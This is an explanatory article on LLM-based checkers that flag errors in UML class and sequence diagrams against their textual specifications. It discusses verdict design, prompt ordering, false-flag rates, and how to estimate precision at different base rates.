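# Reviewing the errors that an LLM flags in engineering models

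## What the assistant checks and what a flag means

Engineers describe a system before they build it. Part of the description is prose, such as a list of requirements or a few paragraphs from a client. Another part is often a model, which is a diagram or table that shows the things the system deals with, how they relate and what happens in which order. People make mistakes when they turn the prose into a model. A large language model (LLM) can help find these mistakes by comparing each piece of the model with the text and flagging the pieces that look wrong. Some of its flags are mistaken, so a person has to decide whether each one is correct.

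"Model" here means the engineering artefact, not the AI. The specification is the text that the model should represent. A model element is one checkable part of the model, such as an attribute or a message. The checker is the LLM together with the ordinary code around it. The reviewer is the person who accepts or dismisses the checker's flags, often the modeller who drew the diagram.

### Class diagrams, sequence diagrams and what engineers build on them

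A domain model records the concepts that matter in a field and the relations among them. Modellers usually draw it as a class diagram in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the standard notation for software. Each box is a class, or kind of thing, and lists the attributes that things of that kind have. A line between two boxes is an association, with a multiplicity at each end. *Consistency of UML class, object and statechart diagrams using ontology reasoners* (2022) defines multiplicity as the number of objects of one class that may link to an object of the other. A 1 means exactly one, and an asterisk means any number. Inheritance makes one class (the subclass) a special case of another (the superclass), and the subclass has all the superclass's attributes.

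Shimangaud, Burgueño and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Alignments between Textual Specifications and Domain Models*, present a checker for class diagrams and explain it with a garage. Their specification has six sentences:

1. The garage offers two types of service for cars, repairs and maintenance.
2. It registers the plate number of each car.
3. For every service it records the date and the type.
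4. For a repair it also notes the part, which may be the engine, the transmission, the lights or the braking system.
5. For maintenance it stores the date until which the service is valid.
6. Each service happens in a specific garage, and every garage has its own address.

In the class diagram, Repair and Maintenance are subclasses of Service. An association joins Service to Garage. Its Garage end is named "place" and has a multiplicity of 1, and its Service end is named "provides" and has an asterisk as its multiplicity. So each service takes place in one garage, and a garage can provide any number of services.

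These small marks matter because programs turn them into code. *Automated Prototype Generation from Formal Requirements Model* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that generates Java from class diagrams. The generated class holds a list of references for a "many" end and a single reference for a "one" end, and the code that adds or removes links differs as well. If the modeller had put a 1 at the "provides" end, each garage object would have room for only one service, and recording a second would overwrite the first. If the modeller had wrongly made Maintenance the superclass of Repair, every repair would inherit an expiry date that the specification reserves for maintenance.

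A sequence diagram describes behaviour by showing the participants in an interaction, each with a lifeline, and the messages that pass between them, in order from top to bottom (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, *MCeT*, 2025). The paper's example has three participants, Alice, Bob and Cat. Under the requirements, Bob shows some data to Alice, but in the diagram he sends the message to Cat. The diagram also contains an error branch that has no basis in the requirements.

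A model can also put steps in the wrong order, which may be dangerous in a car. One test scenario in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) is a driver-assistance function that brakes before it has detected the pedestrian.

Errors of this sort can carry over from the design into the hazard analysis, where engineers work out which failures could hurt someone and how a failure in one part reaches the others. *INSiDER* (2021) describes a method for keeping this analysis consistent with the design. Every component of the system model has a counterpart in the safety model, and every connection between components becomes a connection between possible failures. If the designer leaves out a connection, the safety model lacks it too, and a test of whether the two models agree won't detect the omission. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software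 Engineering with LLMs*, see the same danger in formal verification, where a program proves properties of a model. If the model is well formed but has the wrong meaning, the results are unsound and may give developers false confidence.

Modelling tools already catch some errors. But *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026), which concerns a language for modelling whole systems, notes that a parser finds only violations of the notation's grammar and cannot determine whether the model reflects valid engineering intent. A parser would accept a 1 at the "provides" end, for example, because it is valid UML. Letting an LLM draw the diagram does not prevent such errors either. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) reports a case where the LLM planned an association from many order lines to one product type and then wrote a one-to-one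 association into the diagram.

### Three verdicts on the garage

Shimangaud and colleagues' checker turns each model element into a short English sentence. It then uses an LLM to compare that sentence with the matching sentences in the specification, and returns one of three verdicts.

"Aligned" means that the element and the text convey the same information. For example, the element's sentence for the attribute "date" of Service is "A service has a date." Sentence 3 of the specification covers both the date and the type, but the checker accepts the attribute because the specification includes what it expresses.

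Misaligned means that the diagram and the text contradict each other. The published garage diagram has no such error, so this example introduces one by changing the multiplicity at "place" from 1 to an asterisk. A service could then take place in any number of garages, but according to sentence 6, each service happens in "a specific garage". A working checker should mark this end as misaligned. An error deliberately put into a model to test a checker or a reviewer is called a seeded error. Shimangaud and colleagues seeded wrong multiplicities like this one, along with wrong superclasses, to test their checker.

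Unclassified means that the checker found too little evidence either way. In the garage diagram, the attribute "name" of the class Part would probably be unclassified, because the specification lists kinds of part but never mentions that a part has a name. This is an inference, since Shimangaud and colleagues give no verdict for this attribute. They do report a similar case from their tests, in which the checker could not confirm that a savings account has a balance because the text left it implicit.

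A flag is the warning that goes with the verdict "misaligned". The other two verdicts produce no flag, but an element without a flag is not necessarily correct, because an unclassified element may be right or wrong. Shimangaud and colleagues also list errors that the checker cannot detect: attributes with the wrong type, attributes in the wrong class, and elements that are missing or unnecessary. If the modeller had forgotten the garage's address, for example, there would be no element to flag.

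### Counting right and wrong flags

To judge a checker, someone has to know which elements are wrong. Several different diagrams can fit the same specification, so an element counts as wrong if it conflicts with the specification, not merely because another modeller would have drawn it differently. A false flag is a flag on a correct element.

The counts below are invented. They describe a checker that has gone through 200 elements, 20 of them wrong.

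| | Flagged as misaligned | Unclassified | Marked as aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element is wrong | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Element is correct | 9 | 31 | 140 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 34 | 141 | 200 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all elements that are wrong before any checking: 20 of 200, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of wrong elements that get a flag: 16 of 20, or 80%.
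- **Precision** is the share of flags that point to real errors: 16 of 25, or 64%.
- The **false-flag rate** is the share of correct elements that get a flag: 9 of 180, or 5%.

Precision and the false-flag rate are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same nine false flags. A reviewer looking at a flag needs the precision, which is how likely the flag is to be right. Here more than a third of the flags are false. The false-flag rate is useful to someone who has drawn an element correctly and wants to know how likely the checker is to flag it anyway, which here is one time in twenty.

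Precision can also change while the false-flag rate stays the same. If this checker reviews 200 elements that are all correct, a false-flag rate of 5% means it will raise about ten flags, all false, so its precision will be zero. When Shimangaud and colleagues ran their checker on diagrams they took to be free of errors, it raised two flags, both necessarily false. Precision depends on how many errors there are to find, so a precision figure means little without the base rate of errors.

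Shimangaud and colleagues calculate precision separately for aligned and misaligned elements, and then for both together. In the invented table, the combined figure would be 156 correct verdicts out of 166, or 94%. A combined figure like this greatly overstates the reliability of a flag, because the 140 easy confirmations far outnumber the nine false flags.

### Leaving the decision to the modeller

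Shimangaud and colleagues suggest that a modelling tool should highlight aligned elements as "verified correct" and misaligned ones only as "suspected incorrect". Their checker's precision for misaligned elements is below 100%, so some of its flags are false. The modeller should therefore be able to read the specification sentence that contradicts the element, along with the LLM's reasoning, and then decide whether the element is wrong or the warning should be discarded.

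Correcting the invented error in the garage example would take seconds. The modeller would select the flagged end, see sentence 6 beside it and change the asterisk back to 1.

One of the two flags that were actually wrong shows more clearly how the reasoning helps a modeller judge a flag. In the specification of a board game, a player may pose hypotheses until they announce an incorrect one. The diagram allowed a player any number of hypotheses. The LLM reasoned that this was correct until the incorrect announcement but that the number should be zero afterwards, so the checker flagged the multiplicity. The sentence alone might well persuade a hurried modeller that something is wrong. With the reasoning, the modeller can see that the flag is mistaken, because a domain model normally leaves out such changes over time.

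Modellers may not catch the checker's mistakes. A reviewer over-relies on the checker by accepting a false flag or by trusting an element because it has no flag, and under-relies on it by dismissing a correct flag. Shimangaud and colleagues make a sensible design argument for showing the sentence and the reasoning, but they had not yet tested how people use them. They planned to build the checker into an assistant for a modelling tool and then run a user study.

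Both false flags concerned multiplicities. For attributes, inheritance and enumerations (fixed lists of values, such as the four kinds of car part), the researchers suggest that the checker could work without human review if further experiments confirm that it makes no mistakes on these.

### Checking as a small part of the research

Most researchers who bring LLMs into modelling want them to produce models. Rahmanian, Sami and Yu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams*, reviewed 64 studies from 2023 to 2025. They list 27 that generate complete diagrams from text, three that generate parts of diagrams, and five that evaluate a diagram. Three of those five are not checkers in the sense used here, because they grade diagrams against a reference solution or fixed criteria without a diagnosis that would help a modeller see which element to fix. Another dozen studies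 support teaching, and some of these give feedback on students' diagrams, so the exact number of checkers depends on whether those are included.

The other reviews of 2026 reached similar conclusions, though each covered a different part of the field. Newcomb and Ochoa searched for work on formal models and model checking and selected 34 articles, most of which are also about generating models. The few that compare an existing model with its text include one on MCeT, the checker for sequence diagrams by Ahmed and colleagues, and one on design models in Simulink, a tool for simulating technical systems. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (Radosky and Polasek, 2026) analysed 57 papers from four leading software engineering venues in 2024 and 2025, very few of which dealt with software modelling at all.

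The LLMs in this literature are also old. Newcomb and Ochoa found that most studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The newest LLMs in their sample, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, each appeared in one article. Shimangaud and colleagues used GPT-4o. A current LLM may well raise fewer false flags, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

Rahmanian and colleagues conclude that LLMs currently suit assistive roles in which human modellers keep authority over design choices. This supports the proposal for the garage checker only weakly, because although several of the studies they reviewed reported better results with a person involved, none of these comparisons had controlled conditions and matched baselines. The improvement may have had other causes. Newcomb and Ochoa call for user studies of how easy such tools are to learn and use, and how much people trust them.

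## Building a checker that seldom flags correct elements

The garage checker raised only two false flags on the diagrams that Shimangaud and colleagues took to be correct. One likely reason is that the LLM has a small task. It answers yes, no or not sure to questions about two sentences at a time, without ever receiving the whole diagram or the whole specification, and ordinary code does everything else.

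### Turning a diagram into sentences

The code starts with the specification. It works out what the pronouns refer to, picks out the nouns and the relations between them, and records which sentences mention each one. In the garage text, it links "service" to sentences 1, 3, 5 and 6, and "date" to sentence 3.

The checker then cuts the diagram into slices. Each slice holds one model element plus the minimum needed to make the slice valid UML. For the attribute "date", that minimum is the class Service. For an association, it is the two classes and the two ends, although the checker later judges each end separately.

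Next, the code compares the names in each slice with the nouns and relations from the specification and attaches the sentences that seem to be about the same thing. The "place" end of the association between Service and Garage gets sentences 1 and 6. Finally, fixed templates turn each slice into English:

- Attribute: "A service has a date."
- Association end: "A service has a place which is a garage."
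- Inheritance: "Repair is a type of service."
- Composition (an association between a whole and its parts): "A car is made up of parts."
- Enumeration value: "Engine is a part type."

These examples express multiplicity only through grammar. The singular "a place" stands for a 1 and the plural "services" for an asterisk. When an end explicitly allows zero, the template uses "can have", and in two cases the LLM could not determine whether "can have reservations" covers having none. A builder could try stating the number directly, as in "Each service has exactly one garage."

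Shimangaud and colleagues could have used an LLM for all of these steps, but they already had code that read and matched the sentences better than the LLMs available to them. Templates are also cheap and produce the same sentence every time. Those advantages remain, but a current LLM may well match sentences better than the old code did.

Clumsy sentences caused many of the checker's failures. In 25 cases the modeller hadn't named an association end, so the template used "has" by default and produced sentences like "A section has a restaurant", which reverses the relation. For a bank and its accounts, the LLM interpreted "made up of" physically and could not confirm that a bank consists of accounts. In a library diagram, it could not determine what an enumeration called "Status" referred to, but confirmed the element once it was renamed "Loan Status". These problems left elements unclassified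 but produced no false flags.

### Three questions in a fixed order

For each matched sentence, the checker can ask the LLM three things:

1. Are the two sentences equivalent?
2. If not, do they contradict each other?
3. If not, does the element's sentence follow from the specification sentence?

It tests for equivalence with five wordings of the question, and for contradiction and inclusion with seven each, so one pair of sentences can take 19 queries. Every query opens a new session, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. A test succeeds if "yes" gets more votes than either "no" or "not sure".

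The wording of a question can change the LLM's answer. Shimangaud and colleagues gave the LLM a sentence about a football player who can be sold to another team, and asked whether it covers the claim that a player plays for a team. The LLM answered yes when they asked whether the claim could be "implied", but no when they asked whether it could be "derived".

They therefore tested a larger set of wordings on 26 model elements. They dropped those that led to wrong answers and those that never disagreed with the rest. They also favoured wordings that produced the answer "not sure" when the two sentences were unrelated, because the matching step sometimes pairs the wrong sentences.

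The attribute "date" shows how the three tests work together. The first fails because sentence 3 also records the type of service. The second fails because nothing in sentence 3 contradicts the attribute. The third succeeds, so the checker marks the attribute as aligned.

When an element has several matched sentences, the checker must rank the results. If any sentence is equivalent to the element, the checker marks the element as aligned, even if others contradict it. If none is equivalent but at least one contradicts the element, the checker flags it. Inclusion counts only if the checker finds neither equivalence nor contradiction.

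Equivalence comes first because a little extra detail in the specification was enough for the LLMs to answer "no", so a "yes" is strong evidence. Contradiction comes second for a similar reason, since the LLMs reported one only when both sentences described the same property in the same context and gave conflicting accounts of it. Inclusion is the weakest test, but it is necessary because specifications often put several properties in one sentence, while a diagram shows them separately.

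The contradiction with sentence 6 should be enough for the checker to flag the seeded error at the "place" end, even though sentence 1 is irrelevant to how many garages a service takes place in.

The same rule means that a wrong match can cause a false flag, which is how one of the two false flags arose. The board game's specification described two associations between the same two classes, and the checker compared one association with a sentence about the other. The LLM detected a difference in multiplicity that was real but irrelevant.

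The checker leaves an element unclassified if no test succeeds for any sentence. Of the 443 elements it judged in the supposedly correct diagrams, it confirmed 337, flagged two and left 104 unclassified. If it had been limited to two verdicts and had flagged those 104, it would have raised 106 false flags instead of two. Confirming them all would have kept the number at two, but on other diagrams the checker would then have approved errors without evidence.

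In one of the 104 cases, a banking diagram gives each user an e-mail address, while the specification describes what happens if a user has not registered one. The LLM's output raised the possibility that users might add or remove an address over time, and it returned the third verdict, that more context was needed. If the only verdicts had been "right" and "wrong", it could easily have marked the attribute wrong.

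The tradeoff is that the checker misses some errors. On diagrams with seeded errors, all 50 of its flags (a small sample) were correct, but it missed 24 of the 74 errors.

### Checking a sequence diagram from both ends

The garage checker goes through the elements of the diagram, so it can't notice that one is missing. MCeT, the checker for sequence diagrams, also works in the other direction. Ahmed and colleagues combine three checks:

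- The **whole-diagram check** gives the LLM the full diagram and all the requirements and asks for a list of problems.
- The **diagram-atom check** takes one message at a time, with its sender and receiver, and compares it with the requirements. The LLM also sees the full diagram for context.
- The **requirement-atom check** first has the LLM split the requirements into statements with at most one action each, such as "Cat shall return the user data to Bob". It then looks for each statement in the diagram.

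For each check, the LLM answers five times, and MCeT keeps the problems that recur in about half of the answers.

Ahmed and colleagues ran this checker, which used GPT-4o-mini, on 76 diagrams that ChatGPT had drawn from requirements, many of them from industrial projects. Two of the researchers judged by hand whether each flag was right. A flag could also point to something missing from the diagram.

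| Check | Flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagram | 134 | 56 | 0.58 |
| Diagram atoms | 505 | 251 | 0.50 |
| Requirement atoms | 885 | 121 | 0.86 |
| All three combined | 1,524 | 428 | 0.72 |
| Combined, after the cross-check | 1,155 | 217 | 0.81 |

The diagram-atom check does badly because a message's meaning depends on what surrounds it. In one diagram, a message sat inside a block that applies only when the autopilot requests support, yet the LLM flagged the message for lacking this condition. A requirement atom makes sense on its own, so the LLM only has to find its counterpart in the diagram.

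The cross-check relies on this difference. MCeT treats the requirement atoms for which it found no problem as settled. It then gives the LLM the flags from the other two checks and asks which of them conflict with a settled requirement. The prompt attributes the flags to a junior engineer and the settled requirements to a senior one. In the example with Alice, Bob and Cat, the diagram-atom check flagged the message returning data from Cat to Bob as going the wrong way. This flag conflicts with the requirement that Cat return the data to Bob, so MCeT drops it.

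The cross-check sometimes discards a correct flag. In a diagram for a pharmacy, the message "Navigate to the website" runs from the patient back to the patient, when it should go to the website. The diagram-atom check flagged this error. But the requirement-atom check had found a message about navigating to the website, overlooked where it went, and counted the requirement as met, so the cross-check discarded the flag.

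The cross-check often removed true flags. Of the 369 flags it removed, 158 were true and 211 were false. Among the flags from the whole-diagram check, it removed more true ones (35) than false ones (30). Precision still rose from 0.72 to 0.81, but partly because the cross-check removed flags from the two weak checks and left the requirement-atom flags untouched. The requirement-atom check alone had a precision of 0.86 and found 80 of the problems that experienced engineers had reported in these diagrams, compared with 88 for the full combination.

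How much the extra checks help also depends on the LLM. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test on eight diagrams with stronger LLMs. With GPT-4o, the full combination barely improved on the whole-diagram check's precision (0.84 versus 0.83), but it raised the number of correct flags from 10 to 54. Eight diagrams are weak evidence, but they suggest that splitting up the work mainly improves precision for weak LLMs and coverage for strong ones.

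### Reason first, verdict second

Both checkers used LLMs of the GPT-4o generation, so their percentages are mainly evidence about how to design a checker. Evidence on newer LLMs comes from code review, where the LLM compares a program with its description. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether asking the LLM for an explanation helps.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five LLMs more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. They used three prompts. The first called for only a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. The second also called for a short explanation. The third called for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

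GPT-4o became far worse at recognising correct code when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On one of the three task collections, its false-flag rate was 26% with the plain question, 59% when it also had to give an explanation, and 73% when it had to give an explanation and a fix. It missed fewer faulty programs with the longer prompts, but it had missed only 2% with the plain question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-flag rate rose less, from 26% to 36%. Compared with the plain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1 raised slightly fewer false flags when asked for an explanation, but more when also asked for a fix.

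*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 LLMs on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of 114 specifications came with a correct and a faulty design, and the LLM saw one design at a time. Eleven of the LLMs missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they wrongly flagged ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

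The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. Mahmud then tried asking for the reason before the verdict, telling the LLM to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step, and doing both. The table gives the false-flag rates for the three LLMs that improved most with both changes.

| | Verdict, then short reason | Verdict, then step-by-step reasoning | Short reason, then verdict | Step-by-step reasoning, then verdict |
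|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 61% | 33% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% | 59% | 24% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 34% | 27% | 16% |

Step-by-step reasoning did little when it came after the verdict. Putting even a short reason before the verdict helped all three LLMs, and putting step-by-step reasoning there helped most.

The order of the output reconciles the two studies. Each word an LLM writes can depend only on the text before it. All three of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to improve it. Asking for an explanation can still make the verdict worse, because the LLM processes the whole prompt before it answers. A prompt that also asks about faults and fixes may make it more likely to report a fault.

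This is an inference, since neither study ran Jin and Chen's prompts in the reverse order, and the two used different programming languages and mostly different LLMs. But both show signs of it. When GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, GPT-4o had nearly always rejected a program and then defended it in the explanation. Mahmud found 15 answers in which the LLM gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a circuit correct and then worked out that it computed the wrong function. When the LLM gave its reason first, all 15 answers were correct.

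Reasoning before answering made some LLMs miss more faults. The share of missed faults rose from 2% to 9% for GPT-4.1 and from 3% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. Results changed little for LLMs that already reason at length before they answer. Still, reasoning first is easy to try in a model checker. In the football example that Shimangaud and colleagues print, the LLM answers "yes" or "no" and then gives the reason, so putting the reason first may improve their checker.

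The false flags in the code studies had similar causes. Mahmud found misapplied language rules and invented requirements, such as ones about timing that the specification never mentions. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false flags and found that 14% relied on an invented requirement and 48% were vague claims that the logic was wrong. The garage checker has some protection against such flags because each flag must rest on a contradiction with a particular sentence of the specification.

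A correct flag can also come with a wrong reason. Mahmud had two LLMs audit the explanations for all 1,309 correctly flagged designs, with a third to settle disagreements. The auditors saw both versions of the design and the output of the failed simulation. In 94% of cases, the explanation identified the real fault. Most of the other explanations made false technical claims, and some were too vague to be useful. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a circuit with a faulty reset, but their explanations attributed the fault to a legal construct and never mentioned the reset.

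Weak LLMs did much worse. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but explained only 41% of them correctly. An LLM that rejects a large share of all designs will flag many faulty ones by chance.

Both auditors rated explanations from their own provider's LLMs more favourably, so a person checked the 50 explanations that the auditors had labelled as false claims and agreed with 48 of the labels. Counting a model checker's correct flags therefore isn't enough. A modeller who gets a correct flag with the wrong reason may change the wrong thing, or dismiss the flag because the reason is obviously mistaken.

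### Trying to refute a flag before showing it

Another way to remove false flags is to have an LLM argue against them. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for security flaws and other defects using LLM agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools. Each suspected flaw had to survive several rounds of review. Some agents tried to refute it while others defended it. In the first round, the refuting agents saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it, so that a persuasive argument couldn't sway them. Later rounds included a practical test, followed by a critique from an LLM of a different family. The process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws.

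The best evidence for the practical test comes from a failure that happened before the test was compulsory. The agents reported a weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and more than 80 of them endorsed the finding, including ten whose job was to verify it. A fresh agent then compiled the library, ran three test cases and found that the weakness didn't exist. The others had all made the same wrong assumption about how the software handles a manipulated message.

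Agents can also agree to dismiss a real flaw. In another project, they unanimously rejected one because triggering it seemed to require an implausibly large file. An agent with a different task later found a small file that triggered it. Agarwal concludes that unanimity among agents should not raise confidence by itself.

The 79% doesn't measure precision, because nobody knows how many of the discarded suspicions were justified. One person ran the whole project, changed the method along the way and never tested the parts separately. The critic from another LLM family rejected only about five findings, but these were false findings that had passed every other check.

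Jin and Chen provide firmer numbers on testing. When an LLM rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions against tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed a test. On the same tasks as before, this cut the five LLMs' average false-flag rate from 55% to 16%, but the share of faulty programs accepted rose slightly for most of them.

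A class diagram doesn't run, so it has to be tested another way. One untested possibility is to build a small example that the diagram allows, such as one oil change that takes place in two garages at once, and ask whether the specification permits it. This question would be more concrete than asking whether a multiplicity is right, but someone still has to answer it, and an LLM could repeat its mistake.

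Agarwal's work on the text of the C++ language standard is closer to this situation, because there was no program to run for the prose. Several agents confirmed a "defect" that was a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between revisions. The refutation rounds caught the mistake. In a modelling project, the explanation for an odd-looking multiplicity may likewise be in meeting minutes, which a checker that has only the specification can't see.

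### Choices for a builder

Whether a checker should start from the model elements or from the requirements depends on when it runs. Starting from the elements suits a diagram that someone is still drawing, because the checker doesn't flag missing elements. Starting from the requirements finds omissions, but on an unfinished diagram it would flag everything the modeller hasn't added yet. A tool could start from the elements during editing and from the requirements once the modeller declares the diagram finished.

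Allowing the LLM to give the third verdict doesn't ensure that it will. Mahmud's standard prompt let the LLMs abstain, but none did in 2,736 answers. Shimangaud and colleagues got their "unclassified" verdicts by selecting wordings that drew a "not sure" for unrelated sentences and by requiring a winning vote before the checker gave a definite verdict.

Majority voting helps only if the answers can differ. Mahmud asked three LLMs the same question five times each and took the majority answer, which left accuracy unchanged or made it slightly worse. In about 93% of cases all five answers agreed, and many of these unanimous answers were wrong. This is evidence against repeating the same prompt, as MCeT does. It is weaker evidence against the garage checker's voting, because that checker varies the wording, but neither paper measures the effect of its voting.

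A second LLM from another provider is a better source of disagreement. Mahmud calculated the result of flagging a design only when both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as faulty. The pair would have wrongly flagged one of 114 correct designs, compared with two for Claude alone and six for Gemini alone, and would have missed four of 114 faulty designs. Both were among the best LLMs in the same test, so a new pair might do less well. The two disagreed on only nine of the 228 designs, and a modelling tool could mark such cases as "unclassified".

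Checking one diagram with 14 elements cost Shimangaud and colleagues $5.82 and took about a minute when they sent all the questions at once. When they asked one question at a time and stopped as soon as the vote was decided, the check cost $1.79 but took almost 25 minutes. The slower method is fine for a check that runs overnight. A modeller who has just drawn an association will want the answer sooner, and for a single element the faster method should cost well under a dollar.

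## Measuring precision and predicting it on real models

A team that adopts a checker wants to know what share of its flags will be right on the team's own diagrams. A published precision figure can't be applied directly, because it depends on the diagrams in the test. Estimating precision on the team's diagrams takes a measurement and then a calculation.

The measurement has five steps:

1. Collect models together with their specifications, leaving out any that helped to tune the checker's prompts.
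2. Establish which elements are wrong.
3. Run the checker.
4. Count the correct flags, the false flags, the missed errors and the correct elements.
5. State how far chance could have shifted the counts.

Most of the work in testing a checker is establishing which elements are wrong. A tester can run the checker on real material and have people judge each flag, or insert known errors and count how many the checker finds. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers whose developers did both. To measure precision, they sampled 60 papers with at least one potentially serious flag and judged all 316 flags in them. To measure recall, they inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and counted how many the checker found.

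Judging flags doesn't give recall, because nobody checks the unflagged passages. Seeding errors does, but it doesn't give precision. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The study seeded errors into research papers to test LLM reviewers. When a reviewer objected to a passage that hadn't been altered, only an expert could tell whether the objection was false or pointed to a mistake that was already there.

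### Thirty specifications and 74 seeded errors

Shimangaud and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from diagrams they took to be correct. They used 30 specifications from a public collection, on subjects from restaurants to bank cards. A professor who teaches modelling drew new diagrams to replace those in the collection that came from ChatGPT. They ran the checker on these diagrams and then on copies with seeded errors.

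To seed errors, they started from a published list of 50 ways to damage a domain model. Many of these add or remove elements, which their checker can't detect. Only three suited the test: turning an association into a composition, changing a multiplicity, and changing the superclass or subclass in an inheritance. They made each change to a random 20% of the eligible elements, rounding up, and checked by hand that every change contradicted the specification. They dropped two diagrams in which none of these changes would have produced an error, leaving 28.

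| | Diagrams taken to be correct | Diagrams with seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct elements | 443 | 301 |
| Correct elements confirmed | 337 | 234 |
| Correct elements flagged (false flags) | 2 | 0 |
| Correct elements left unclassified | 104 | 67 |
| Wrong elements | 0 | 74 |
| Wrong elements flagged | – | 50 |
| Wrong elements missed | – | 24 |

The LLM flagged 50 of the 74 errors in the seeded diagrams, a recall of 68%. The paper's conclusion gives the recall for misaligned elements as 78%, but this is probably a slip, because 78% is the figure for correct elements (234 of 301). The printed totals also leave out the first of the 28 diagrams. Including it gives 54 of 79, which is still 68%.

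The absence of false flags in the second run is weaker evidence of precision than it seems. The seeded diagrams are copies of the first set, so their 301 correct elements are not new. The two associations that had drawn false flags also happened to receive seeded errors, so the checker could not repeat those false flags.

### What 50 correct flags out of 50 prove

A checker can score perfectly on a small sample and still make a fair number of mistakes in the long run. If a share q of its flags is false in the long run, the chance of getting 50 correct flags in a row is (1 − q)^50. That chance is 61% when 1% of flags are false, and it falls to 5% when 5.8% are false.

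The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of false flags is therefore 5.8%. The two-sided bound, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, is 7.1%. So a score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true precision of 93% or 94%.

If none of n flags is false, the one-sided upper bound on the share of false flags is about 3 divided by n. A tester would therefore need about 300 flags, none of them false, to show that fewer than 1% of flags are false.

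When there are false flags, the Clopper–Pearson method gives confidence limits for the false-flag rate, and Mahmud uses it for the code reviewers. Two false flags on 443 correct elements are a rate of 0.45%, but the two-sided upper bound is 1.6%, more than three times as high.

These bounds are too optimistic because they treat every element as an independent trial, when one confusing specification can affect many elements at once. Both false flags came from the board game, whose specification is the longest of the 30 and uses "hypothesis" and "question" for the same thing. One of the 30 specifications therefore produced false flags, and the two-sided upper bound on that share is 17%. A better test would have more specifications, not just more elements. Nguyen and colleagues account for this kind of clustering by resampling whole papers to calculate their intervals, and a tester could resample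 whole diagrams.

### Why a checker looks worse as the model improves

The 50 correct flags also came from diagrams in which about a fifth of the elements were wrong. To predict precision at another base rate, a tester can combine that base rate with the recall and the false-flag rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

If 200 of 1,000 elements are wrong, a recall of 68% gives 136 correct flags. A false-flag rate of 2 in 443 gives 3.6 false flags among the 800 correct elements. Precision is therefore 136 out of 139.6, or 97%. The table repeats the calculation for lower base rates, and its last column uses the upper bound of 1.6% for the false-flag rate.

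| Share of elements that are wrong | Correct flags per 1,000 elements | False flags per 1,000 elements | Precision | Precision with a false-flag rate of 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 136 | 3.6 | 97% | 91% |
| 5% | 34 | 4.3 | 89% | 69% |
| 1% | 6.8 | 4.5 | 60% | 30% |

The checker is equally good in every row. When errors are rarer, it has fewer to find but about as many correct elements to flag by mistake. At a base rate of 1%, the same test results are compatible with either 60% or 30% of flags being right.

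A modeller can notice this effect within an hour. Suppose a diagram has 1,000 elements and 50 errors, and the checker raises 34 correct flags and four false ones. The modeller corrects the 34 errors and runs the checker again. If its verdicts on the unchanged elements stay the same, it misses the other 16 errors again and raises only the four false flags. Its precision drops from 89% to zero, even though it has helped to remove about two thirds of the errors.

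Precision measured on rough drafts will therefore be too high for diagrams that someone has already reviewed. The test of MCeT probably has this bias, because the researchers who assembled its ChatGPT-drawn diagrams had deliberately made some of the requirements ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues counted 938 correct flags on 76 diagrams, about 12 per diagram. On diagrams with fewer problems, MCeT's precision would probably fall below its published 0.81.

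### When people disagree about what is wrong

All of these calculations depend on someone knowing which elements are wrong. Two of MCeT's developers separately judged every flag on 16 diagrams to test how far they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The paper doesn't report how many flags the two disagreed on, but we can make a rough estimate. After discussing their differences, they accepted 190 of the 261 flags, or 73%. Two people who each accepted 73% of flags at random would agree on about 60% of them, so a kappa of 0.79 means that the two agreed on about 92% of the flags and disagreed on about one in twelve.

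That is tolerable when a fifth of the flags are false, as with MCeT. It would be far too much for testing a claim that 1% are false, because the result would depend mainly on who judged the flags. After this trial, the two developers divided the remaining flags between them, so most flags had only one judge, who had also helped build the tool.

Measuring precision against an existing list of known errors can understate it, because the list may be incomplete. Experienced engineers had already reported problems in the same diagrams, but 391 of MCeT's 938 correct flags concerned problems they hadn't reported. If Ahmed and colleagues had treated the engineers' list as complete, they would have counted those 391 as false flags and measured a precision of 47% instead of 81%.

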